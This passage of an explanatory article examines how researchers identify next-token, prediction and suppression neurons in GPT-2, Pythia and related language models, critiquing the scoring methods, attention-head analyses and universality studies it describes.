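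But being near the average doesn't by itself explain high congruence. A neuron's dot product with the average embedding is the average of its dot products with all tokens, so a token exactly at the average would fall in the middle of every neuron's ranking. To rank at the top for many neurons, the odd tokens must differ from the average in a shared direction, which training may well produce. A token that never appears in the training text gets no updates as an input, but training lowers its output score at every position. Training therefore pushes the embeddings of all unused tokens in similar ways, and because GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, the effect appears in both.

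Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, tested for hubs in five larger models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. They found that the hubs were mostly junk tokens when they measured distances between unembedding vectors, but common tokens such as "the" and the comma when they ranked tokens by predicted probability in a context. Miller and Neo's measure is a dot product with token vectors, as in prediction, but the tokens that stood out were junk, as in the distance measurements. The hubness explanation remains a conjecture because Nielsen and colleagues studied neither GPT-2 nor individual neurons.

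The mutual-exclusivity score largely avoids the problem in any case. If a neuron has similar congruence with many odd tokens, its best token leads the second-best by only a small margin, so the product of the two leads is small.

### Dot product or cosine

A commenter on the post asked why Miller and Neo had used the dot product instead of cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths of the two vectors. They replied that the length matters. Two neurons that write in exactly the direction of " an" both have a cosine similarity of 1, but if one's output weight vector is a hundred times as long, it changes the logit a hundred times as much at the same activation.

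The reader objected that the length of the output weights is partly arbitrary. A ReLU neuron's activation equals its input whenever the input is positive, so halving its input weights and bias halves its activation on every text. Doubling its output weights as well leaves the vector it adds to the residual stream unchanged, so the model behaves identically. However, this doubles the neuron's congruence with every token without changing its cosine similarity with any of them.

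GPT-2 uses GELU, so the trade is only approximate, as the reader later acknowledged. If z is the neuron's input including the bias, the original neuron has activation GELU(z), and the rescaled one acts as if its activation were 2·GELU(z/2):

| Input z | GELU(z) | 2·GELU(z/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| −1 | −0.16 | −0.31 |

The two versions nearly agree when the neuron fires strongly, which is when a next-token neuron matters most. Near zero they differ considerably.

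Training may also determine a neuron's scale. If it penalises the squared size of the weights, rescaling a neuron by a factor k changes the penalty to |w_in|²/k² + k²|w_out|², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. A ReLU neuron would then tend to have input and output weights of the same length. However, the gain of the LayerNorm before the MLP can supply part of the input scale, and the penalty probably doesn't apply to it. All neurons in a layer share that gain, so it affects comparisons between layers more than comparisons within one.

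Neo defended the dot product as the neuron's actual effect on the logits, but accepted that the input weights deserved attention. He suggested multiplying congruence by the average of the squared input weights. This overcorrects. Halving the input weights and doubling the output weights doubles congruence but cuts the squared input weights to a quarter, so his score halves. Multiplying by the length of the input weight vector instead would make the two changes cancel, though the score still wouldn't reflect how strongly the neuron fires on real text. The direct effect does reflect this, and it stays the same under the reader's rescaling.

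### What activates the neuron

Miller and Neo looked briefly at what activates neuron 892 by taking the dot product of its input weights with the residual stream after each layer. They saw no sign before layer 16 that the model was preparing to activate the neuron, and no single layer after that was mainly responsible. The dot product rose sharply after the MLP of layer 31.

This last rise comes too late to activate the neuron, which takes its input from the stream before its own MLP block adds anything. Miller and Neo attribute the rise almost entirely to the neuron's own output. The neuron's input weights also have a high dot product with " an", though lower than that of its output weights. The neuron therefore responds partly to a push towards " an" already in the stream and strengthens it, so they concluded that it is at least partly a signal-boosting neuron.

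Amplification makes the test on 10 million tokens harder to interpret. If the neuron fires because earlier layers already favour " an", its activation will correlate with " an" predictions even where it has little effect on them. The patching experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the neuron's activation and measures the effect on the logits.

Amplification also doesn't explain what first pushes the model toward the token. Neo, Cohen and Barez, who introduced the term "next-token neuron" in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), looked for the answer in attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. They took the dot product of each head's output with a neuron's input weights, and found heads that activate a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activates an "as" neuron after phrases like "will be available as early", but not after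 "other kinds of work, such". Removing a head lowered the token's probability more on texts where the head was active than on texts where it wasn't, though the reduction was small. Other heads may have the same effect, or compensate when one is removed.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which the model has yet to produce. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this choice in three newer models. They first trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's embedding whether the word starts with a vowel sound. They trained it on words like "apple" and "banana", whose spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". The classifier got all 41 exceptions right in Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma-3-1B. The embeddings therefore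 contain information about sound, even though the models were trained only on text.

Kim and Lee then fitted a linear map from the residual stream at the position where the model chooses the article to the final state one position later, where it chooses the next word. In late layers, the five most likely tokens decoded through this map included the actual next word about 90% of the time. Shifting the stream along the direction that corresponds to the next word's initial sound flipped 84% to 90% of the choices between "a" and "an" in each model's best layer. They used only examples where the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct, so the results describe how the mechanism works when it succeeds.

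Hanna and Ameisen traced the intermediate steps in Qwen-3 models. They replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output with units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. In the example about financial records, units for "accountant" activate other units that raise the score of "an". Boosting planned-noun units like these made the models choose "an" much more often. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other units fixed, so the noun units raise the score of "an" largely by activating the units for the article.

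Neuron 892 could be such an article unit in GPT-2 Large, with the attention block of layer 26 supplying information about the apple. Qwen-3 similarly defaults to " a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the units for the planned noun, the models did worse on sentences that call for "an", but their performance hardly changed on those that call for "a".

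## Scoring every neuron in GPT-2 Large

Miller and Neo's search for exclusive pairs had found five neurons. In 2024, Neo and colleagues applied a simpler score to every neuron in GPT-2 Large and picked 200 from its last five layers, mainly to study attention heads. A head adds a vector to the residual stream, which later layers take as input, and it is rarely clear from the vector alone what the head does. But if the vector activates a neuron that promotes " go", the head is probably helping to predict " go".

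Their definition of a next-token neuron requires that its output weights match a token's embedding and that its activation correlate with the prediction of that token. The score measures only how well the weights match the embedding.

### One score per neuron

The score of neuron i is its highest congruence with any token:

s_i = max over all tokens t of ⟨w_i, e_t⟩

Here w_i is the neuron's output weights and e_t is the token's embedding. As a procedure:

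1. Take the output weights of one neuron.
2. Compute their dot product with the embedding of each of the 50,257 tokens.
3. Keep the largest result as the neuron's score, and record the token that produced it.
4. Repeat for every neuron, then rank the neurons within each layer by score.

Scoring every neuron in GPT-2 Large takes about 9.3 billion dot products. Negative dot products never count toward the score, so a neuron that strongly suppresses one token and promotes none gets a low score.

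The score also doesn't depend on the runner-up, which was central to Miller and Neo's search. The three invented neurons from the previous section show the difference:

| Neuron | " though" | " however" | "i" | Score s | Tokens for which it is the best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | " though", " however" |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | none |
| C | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | "i" |

C came far ahead of A on mutual exclusivity, with 42 against 7. A comes first on this score, although it barely distinguishes " though" from " however", so a high score doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to one token. The formula also doesn't centre the embeddings, so a neuron that raises all the logits together can score well without favouring any token.

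### The best neuron for each token

To decide which layers to study, Neo and colleagues found the highest-scoring neuron for each token and plotted the distribution of these neurons by layer. They tend to be in the later layers, so the researchers chose the last five, layers 31 to 35.

Those five layers hold 25,600 of the model's 184,320 neurons, or 13.9%. If every neuron were equally likely to be a token's best, the five layers would contain the best neuron for about 7,000 of the 50,257 tokens. Only a higher count would show that the best neurons are concentrated there. The researchers describe the result as a tendency and don't give the share for the last five layers.

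The plot also shows only the top neuron for each token, not how many next-token neurons each layer has. It takes the maximum down each column of the table above, whereas the score takes the maximum along each row, so neuron B never appears. If ten neurons in layer 15 each had a congruence of 9.9 with " though", they wouldn't appear either, because A's is 0.1 higher. The plot can include at most 50,257 different neurons, about 27% of the total, and a rare fragment of computer code counts as much as " the". It also doesn't show whether a neuron ever fires. Comparing whole layers requires a statistic for every neuron, such as the skew and kurtosis that Gurnee and colleagues computed from vocabulary projections.

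Differences in output weight length may explain some of the concentration. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an analysis that found longer MLP output weights in deeper layers but input weights of stable length. Because the plot keeps only the best of thousands of neurons for each token, a modest difference in length has a large effect. If two layers each had 5,120 neurons with output weights pointing in random directions, and the later layer's output weights were 20% longer, the later layer would contain the better neuron for more than nine tokens in ten, even though the directions in both layers were unrelated to the vocabulary.

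The plot therefore can't show whether late neurons' output weights align more closely with token embeddings or are only larger. A second plot using cosine similarity, which a reader had already suggested for the " an" neuron, would help distinguish these possibilities.

The five-layer cut-off is also a matter of convenience. The " an" neuron, in layer 31, is just inside it, but the cut-off excludes the " though" neuron, in layer 28, although that is the best neuron for its token. All the later experiments use neurons from the chosen layers, so they provide no further evidence about where next-token neurons are.

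### From a news article to a phrase

Neo and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the five layers, less than 1% of each layer's neurons. They ran 10,000 texts from the Pile through the model and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each text. For each neuron, they kept the 20 texts where this value was highest.

Many of these texts were long and mostly irrelevant to the neuron, so the researchers cut words from the beginning as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. For the " go" neuron, a news article about plans for a baseball stadium in Oakland shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and". They discarded any text still longer than 100 tokens.

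This makes the examples easy to read, but it favours neurons and heads that respond to short phrases. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses GPT-2 Small to study the harder case of properties that depend on broader patterns in a text, such as writing style and domain.

The 20 texts out of 10,000 that activate a neuron most strongly also show little about what it does at moderate activations, as the researchers acknowledge. They also studied only neurons whose associated tokens are whole words. Neurons that promote the many word fragments in GPT-2's vocabulary may behave differently.

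Neo and colleagues were more confident that their findings didn't depend on one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) had shown that a neuron can seem to represent one thing in one dataset and something else in another. The Pile combines many smaller datasets, and for all 50 neuron-head pairs they tabulated, the texts that activated the neuron most strongly came from at least two of these datasets, most often four.

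### Which heads activate a neuron

To find out which heads make a neuron fire, the researchers took the dot product of each head's output h with the neuron's input weights w_in on every prompt:

A = ⟨h, w_in⟩

They called this the head attribution score. A head in a later layer than the neuron scores zero because its output comes too late to affect the neuron, but a head in the same layer counts because each layer's attention block comes before its MLP.

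A head counts as active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average over heads. Because this threshold is relative, some heads will usually pass it even if none contributes much. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16 of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads would count as active on each prompt.

The formula omits the LayerNorm applied to the residual stream before it reaches the neuron. Dividing by the standard deviation of the stream's entries scales every head's score on a prompt, and therefore the threshold, by the same factor, so the same heads pass. The LayerNorm gain, however, can change different heads' scores by different amounts unless one first folds it into the input weights.

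The formula also covers only a head's direct effect on the neuron. If a head writes something that an MLP in between turns into a signal for the neuron, the head's attribution score could be close to zero.

For each neuron, the researchers kept only the heads that were active on 5 to 15 of its 20 strongest prompts, so that they could compare prompts where a head was active with prompts where it wasn't. This excluded any head that always helps to activate the neuron, so the study doesn't show how much of a neuron's activation depends on context-specific heads.

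The head that activates the " as" neuron after "will be available as early" is also active on "would reach as high", but not on "other kinds of work, such" or "whatever he wants so long". The neuron fires strongly in all four cases, and " as" is the next token in each.

The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, both groups of prompts and asked what made the head active. GPT-4 answered that the head responds to phrases about an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with some speed or level. The researchers' own description is simpler. They say the head is active when " as" completes the pattern "as", adjective, "as". Both descriptions fit the four examples. A text such as "her coat was as white" would help tell them apart, since it fits the pattern but isn't about a time, a range or a speed.

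Other neurons receive input from several such heads. The " number" neuron receives input from one head for rankings, as in "number one", and another for identification numbers, as in "passport number". This suggests that different heads detect different contexts for a word and that the same neuron raises that word's score in all of them.

### How well the explanations predict a head's activity

To score an explanation, Neo and colleagues collected ten new strongly activating prompts from a separate part of the Pile. They gave GPT-4 the explanation alone and asked it to judge for each prompt whether the head would be active. They then compared its answers with the attribution scores:

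E = ½ × (TP/(TP + FP) + TN/(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the prompts that GPT-4 correctly and wrongly called active, and TN and FN count those it correctly and wrongly called inactive. The first fraction is the share of its "active" answers that were right, and the second is the share of its "inactive" answers that were right. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on average, and perfect answers score 1.

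The paper describes E as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but the printed formula is a different measure. The true positive rate is the share of truly active prompts that GPT-4 identifies. The difference matters when an explanation is so vague that GPT-4 calls every prompt active. If seven of the ten prompts are active, the true positive rate is 1 and the true negative rate is 0, which average 0.5. In the printed formula, one of the two fractions becomes 0/0, and the researchers then use only the other, which gives a score of 0.7. If only three prompts were active, the score would be 0.3. With ten prompts per head, individual scores are noisy, and a score of 0.7 may mean very little.

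The averages were only a little above chance. The researchers tried the method with different numbers of prompts for GPT-4 to generalise from:

| Prompts used to write the explanation | Mean explanation score | Skew of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | +0.02 |
| 20 | 0.575 | −0.13 |
| 30 | 0.565 | −0.05 |

The researchers settled on 20, though the means differ by no more than 0.01. They took a negative skew in the explanation scores, meaning a longer tail on the low side, as a sign that most explanations were useful.

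As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons from each of the last five layers. The scores had a skew of +0.23, compared with −0.13 for the next-token neurons. They concluded that the explanations were less useful for random neurons, but skew alone can't establish this. For example, the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a negative skew, yet their average of 0.44 is worse than guessing. Comparing the means would have been more informative.

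GPT-4 was partly responsible for the low explanation scores. Some heads were active only when a phrase occurred for the second time. For example, one prompt contained "huge amounts of money to go" twice, followed by " there" the first time. Such prompts are typical of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the prompts shared no words or topic. GPT-4 missed the repetition and suggested that the head responds to complex contexts or multiple ideas. A low explanation score therefore doesn't show that a head lacks a clear function.

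A more direct test is to have a language model write new texts based on an explanation, then measure how strongly they activate the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues did this in 2026 for parts of a neuron's input weights, which they separated with a method called ROTATE. In neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, they found separate parts for expressions of time, negation, and user interface code. For each part, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that shouldn't. In the four examples they present, the sentences meant to activate the neuron produced significantly higher peak activations. When a neuron has several unrelated triggers, the 20 texts that activate it most strongly may all contain the same one, so relying on them can miss the others.

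### The same heads in smaller models

Neo and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Small and Medium and in two models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They used the last three layers of the 12-layer models and the last four of the 24-layer ones, and took the top 20 neurons there. They report that the explanation scores again leaned towards the high side. Some of the heads they found respond to very recognisable phrases:

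| Model | Layer and neuron | Token | Example of a text on which the head is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10, 2003 | so | "Another 20,000 or so" |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20, 2312 | day | "it may one day" |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20, 2312 (a different head) | day | "in modern-day" |
| Pythia-160M | 9, 602 | about | "very little is known about" |
| Pythia-1.4B | 21, 3152 | at | "Your capital is at risk" |

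The " day" neuron in GPT-2 Medium resembles the " number" neuron in GPT-2 Large, with one head for hopes about the future and another for the present. The score's formula refers only to a token's embedding. Unlike GPT-2, the Pythia models don't have tied embeddings, so their scores should use the unembedding vectors to measure an effect on the output.

These runs suggest that context-specific heads occur in more than one model. The researchers again looked only at the last layers, so they didn't test whether next-token neurons cluster there in the smaller models.

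### Removing a head

The explanation scores depend on GPT-4, but the researchers also tested the heads by ablation. They set one head's output to zero, ran the model on the same prompts as before, and measured how far the probability of the neuron's token fell. The fall was larger where the head was active, and they compared the two groups of prompts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance would produce a gap that large:

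| Model | p-value |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.09 × 10⁻²³ |

Given these p-values, the two groups probably differ, but the p-values don't measure how much a head matters. The falls in probability were small compared with the original probabilities. The trend in the table also doesn't show that heads matter more in larger models, because a p-value also shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and the researchers selected more neurons in GPT-2 Large. The test assumes independent observations, but many of these prompts share a neuron or a head.

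The researchers removed the heads and not the neurons, which is a more serious gap than the small effects. A head's output stays in the residual stream, where it can raise a token's logit directly or activate other neurons that promote the same token. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of " as" from 60% to 55%. If the probability still falls to 56% when the neuron's activation is held at its normal value, the neuron accounts for only one of the five percentage points.

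Without this second measurement, the ablations show that the heads help predict the token, but not that they do so through the neuron. Miller and Neo directly changed neuron 892's activation, so their evidence for its causal role is stronger, though it comes from one pair of prompts.

### Does firing go with the prediction?

The claim that these neurons predict their tokens also needs evidence about activations. Neo and colleagues write that when a neuron with a high score fires strongly, its associated token is typically the model's top prediction, and they cite Appendix A as evidence. But Appendix A is a statement on ethical considerations, and the other appendices contain no measurements of how often a neuron's token is the top prediction when it fires.

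The closest published evidence is a test in *We found an neuron in GPT-2* that used 10 million tokens but covered only seven neurons. The relation was clear for the " an" neuron and the five exclusive pairs but noisy for the " though" neuron. The 2024 score is more like the search that found the " though" neuron, because neither checks a neuron's other tokens.

The prompts that the 2024 paper lists for the " as", " go" and " way" neurons give some support, since the associated token comes next in them. But the researchers chose these prompts to illustrate heads, and a token can come next without being the model's top prediction. The 200 neurons are therefore best regarded as candidates, selected by their weights. Finding out how many meet both parts of the definition would require repeating the test on 10 million tokens for each neuron, including texts on which it fires only moderately.

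## Promotion and suppression by depth in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared how many neurons in each layer favour particular tokens, using five copies of GPT-2 Medium and five Pythia models. Neo and colleagues could find the best neuron for each token, but not these counts. Gurnee and colleagues used two statistics, skew and kurtosis, to describe the shape of a neuron's whole vocabulary projection instead of keeping only its highest score. This also let them identify neurons that mainly suppress tokens.

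### Skew and kurtosis of a projection

Suppose a neuron has a score z_t for each of V tokens. Let μ be the average of these scores and σ their standard deviation. Then

skew = (1/V) Σ ((z_t − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = (1/V) Σ ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴

Both formulas first express each score as a number of standard deviations from the average. Skew averages the cubes of these numbers. Cubing keeps the sign, so skew is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. Kurtosis averages the fourth powers, which ignore the sign and give extreme scores much more weight. A token five standard deviations from the average adds 625 times as much to the kurtosis as a token one standard deviation away. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract the 3 and report excess kurtosis, so figures from different papers aren't always on the same scale.

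An invented vocabulary of 100 tokens, four of them years, shows how the statistics separate different kinds of neuron:

| Invented neuron | Scores | Highest score | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 5 for the four years, 0 for the other 96 tokens | 5 | 0.96 | 4.7 | 23 |
| Suppression | −5 for the four years, 0 for the other 96 tokens | 0 | 0.96 | −4.7 | 23 |
| Partition | 2 for half the tokens, −2 for the other half | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
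| Unspecific | a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 | about 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |

For the first neuron, the average score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so each year token lies 4.9 standard deviations above the average. The fourth power of 4.9 is about 576. Four such tokens out of 100 give a kurtosis of 23, and the other 96 add almost nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues define a prediction neuron as one that raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged, which gives high kurtosis and positive skew. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, which gives equally high kurtosis but negative skew. A partition neuron raises the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the rest. Its kurtosis is low because no token is far from the others, but its variance is high. If the invented neurons were ranked only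 by their highest score, the suppression neuron would come last, below the unspecific one.

### Years, parentheses and leading spaces

GPT-2 Medium has neurons of all three kinds. One prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't, which shifts the prediction towards starting a new word rather than continuing the current one.

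To identify what a neuron's tokens have in common, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each for a property such as containing a digit or being in capitals. A test divides the vocabulary into tokens with and without the property and measures how much of the variance in the scores the division removes:

share explained = 1 − ((1 − β)·variance without + β·variance with) / total variance

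Here β is the share of tokens that have the property. For the invented year neuron, being a year explains all the variation in scores, because all years have one score and all other tokens have another. A property shared by half the vocabulary, including two of the four years, explains none of that variation.

Kurtosis can't replace these tests. If the invented neuron promoted four unrelated tokens instead of four years, its kurtosis would still be 23. When the researchers compared layers, they used skew and kurtosis without checking each neuron's tokens for a common theme, so the comparison may include neurons that promote unrelated tokens.

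Kurtosis also depends on the size of the favoured group. In several of their plots, the researchers use a kurtosis of 10 as a dividing line. If all the other scores in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens follow a normal distribution, a single favoured token would have to score about 25 standard deviations above the average to bring the kurtosis to 10. Tokens in a group of 350, roughly the number of years from 1700 to 2050, would each have to score only about 7 standard deviations above it. A neuron that clearly favours one token can therefore fall below the line, so kurtosis detects neurons that act on groups better than it detects next-token neurons in the strict sense.

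### The depth profile in five copies of GPT-2 Medium

The five copies of GPT-2 Medium come from a replication of OpenAI's model. They have the same design and training data but different random seeds, so they started with different weights. Gurnee and colleagues calculated skew and kurtosis for every neuron in each copy and plotted their distributions in each layer.

Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the halfway point of the network until close to the end, where the balance shifts suddenly to a much larger number of suppression neurons. The curves for the five copies nearly coincide, so the pattern doesn't depend on a particular choice of starting weights.

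Gurnee and colleagues used cosine similarities instead of dot products, so their result also doesn't depend on the length of the output weights. That length may have produced some of the concentration that Neo and colleagues saw.

Dividing by the length of the unembedding vector keeps a token with an unusually long vector from producing extreme scores for many neurons. Dividing by the length of the output weights doesn't affect skew or kurtosis, because it scales all of a neuron's scores by the same factor. The late neurons' higher skew and kurtosis therefore reflect output weights that line up more selectively with particular tokens.

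GPT-2's tied embeddings are another possible source of error. A neuron that points towards the output vector for "1970" also points towards its input vector, so a high score could come from a neuron that adds detail about the current token. GPT-2 Medium has many neurons that respond to the current token, mostly in its first two layers, and Gurnee and colleagues think they act as an extension of the embedding. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate input and output vectors, and got largely the same result. Together, the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments vary the seed, the model size and the embeddings.

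As with the logit lens, neurons in the first half of the layers could still promote tokens in directions that differ from the output directions, but this method wouldn't count them as prediction neurons.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the same classification to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons again appeared around the middle layers, but their number peaked about 85% of the way through the model (around layer 20 of 24) and then fell. Suppression neurons were most common in the last few layers of every model and outnumbered prediction neurons there.

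Microsoft's Phi models had by far the highest shares, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer. Lad and colleagues put this at five to eight times the density in GPT-2, which would make each kind only a few per cent of a GPT-2 layer. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that both kinds also tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a newer model with a gated MLP.

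These results modify Geva and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the late layers both promote and suppress concepts. The strong negative scores that the earlier study found in the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium fit this view.

### Why suppress a token that comes next?

Gurnee and colleagues grouped a suppression neuron's activations by the token that actually came next and found that the neuron fired far more often before tokens from the set it suppresses. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is especially active just before a token such as "1970". This is surprising because one would expect such a neuron to fire where a year would be wrong.

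They think the neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain. For example, "the treaty of" could be followed by a year or a place name. When a year is implausible, as in the middle of a word, there is no year prediction to suppress.

Lowering the score of the right answer can still improve the model's predictions on average. Suppose that in some kind of context a year follows 60% of the time, but the earlier layers have brought its probability to 80%. The odds are then 4 to 1 when they should be 3 to 2. A suppression neuron that lowers the logits of all years by 0.98 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.98), or about 0.375, which corrects them. This makes the prediction worse in the 60% of cases where a year follows and better in the other 40%, but the average error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome) falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

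The researchers also found several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same group of tokens. They take the two findings together as evidence for an ensemble hypothesis, in which each year neuron imperfectly estimates whether a year comes next. Because the neurons' errors are partly independent, the sum of the estimates is more reliable and better calibrated than any single one. In a well-calibrated model, for example, years follow in 60% of the places where the model gives them a probability of 60%.

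How much an ensemble helps depends on how independent the errors are. If n neurons have errors with the same variance v, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten neurons, the variance falls to a tenth of its single-neuron value if their errors are independent, but only to 55% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more neurons cannot bring it below half.

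The firing pattern doesn't reveal this correlation. A suppression neuron that only responds to earlier layers promoting years would also fire before years, since the model is usually right when it predicts one. It would then make the same errors as the earlier neurons. It could still usefully correct overconfidence, but it wouldn't provide independent evidence that a year comes next.

The most direct test would be to measure how far each year neuron's activation departs from what the true probability of a year would call for, then correlate these errors across all the year neurons in a model. The true probability isn't known, and using the actual next token in its place would exaggerate the correlation, because all the neurons would seem to be wrong together wherever the text is unexpected. The probability that a much stronger model assigns to years would be a better substitute.

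A second test is ablation. If the neurons form an ensemble, removing one should do little harm, and removing the whole group should do much more. If the suppression neurons improve calibration, removing them should make the model assign too high a probability to years. Stolfo and colleagues also used their averaging method in LLaMA2 7B to measure how last-layer neurons change the spread of the predictions. They also found that neurons that lower the model's confidence worsen its predictions where it is right and improve them where it is wrong. The same comparison on the year neurons would show whether suppression neurons have this effect for their own group of tokens.

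Lad and colleagues ran a partial test on the ending "ing". They collected 24-token contexts, half of them followed by "ing", and recorded the activations of 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons at the last token. They then trained linear classifiers on these activations to predict whether "ing" came next. Classifiers using several neurons were more accurate than any using only one, and the groups of prediction neurons exceeded the model's own average accuracy. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which fits the finding that these neurons fire when the token they suppress is likely.

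However, this is weak evidence for independent errors. If one neuron responds to "ing" after a form of "to be" and another responds to it after "start" or "keep", a classifier with access to both will do better than with either alone, even though neither neuron is a noisy version of the other. The comparison with the model is also uneven, because the classifiers only made a yes-or-no decision on a balanced set of texts, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

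There are other possible reasons for having several neurons with similar effects. Gurnee and colleagues list five explanations for the near-duplicates they found throughout the network:

- Weight decay, the penalty on large weights during training, may favour spreading a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may reward having spares.
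- Some neurons may be left over from an earlier stage of training.
- The neurons may share a common trigger but differ in their rarer ones.
- The neurons may form an ensemble.

They doubt the second because these models apply dropout to the output of the MLP block, not to individual neurons. The first is also doubtful, at least for ReLU neurons. If a neuron's input and output weights have the same length, which minimises the penalty, replacing it with two neurons that each produce half its output leaves the total penalty unchanged. When the researchers compared the weights of similar neurons, they found very few duplicates. This result fits the last two explanations best but doesn't show which is right.

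### How many neurons recur across seeds

The depth profile is nearly the same in every copy of GPT-2 Medium, but the individual neurons could still differ. Gurnee and colleagues tested this possibility separately by running the copies on the same 100 million tokens of the Pile and correlating the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the others.

With so many neurons to choose from, some will match fairly well by chance. As a baseline, the researchers mixed the activations of each layer with a random matrix, so that each new unit was a blend of thousands of neurons, and looked for the best match among these blends. A neuron's excess correlation is

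excess = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among blends)

They called a neuron universal if this value was above 0.5, a threshold for which they claim no special justification. They ran the same test on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia-160M:

| Model | MLP neurons | Share universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
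| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

(The paper's exact count for GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons, works out at 1.27%.)

Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 Medium are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. But many prediction neurons may have no close counterpart in a copy of the model trained from a different random seed. For example, two copies could have the same number of late-layer neurons that promote years but divide the years among them differently. A neuron's best match in another copy is still usually at a similar depth.

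GPT-2 Small has both a larger number and a larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small, but its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. With the same threshold, they counted 4.74% of the neurons as universal after a quarter of the training, 5.56% after half and 5.71% after three quarters. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because the researchers compared the copies two at a time instead of averaging over four, and they used only 5 million tokens. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. Three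 quarters of the way through training, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

The universal neurons in the last two layers became universal early, and more than 90% of them were still universal at the next measurement. Those in layers 3 to 5 were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the model's predictions considerably. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, so it is weak evidence about prediction neurons. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons made little difference. This is surprising because those are about 94% of the model's MLP neurons, and the result needs replication.

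Larger models are harder to compare in this way because few developers train several copies of them. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead compared models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with up to about 30 billion parameters. These families divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned the activations at the points where both models' tokens end. They counted two neurons, one from each model, as shared if each was the other's best match. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so the resulting shares aren't comparable with the 1.23% for GPT-2 Medium.

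The number of shared neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. If x is the average number of neurons in the two models, the number of shared neurons is roughly

c·x^α

where c is a constant that depends on the families and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an α of 0.6, ten times as many neurons means about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by 60%. The trend disappeared in untrained models, and also when the researchers shuffled the positions of one model's activations, which left only 20 to 100 matches. Across families, at least, larger models have more neurons in common but these make up a smaller part of each model.

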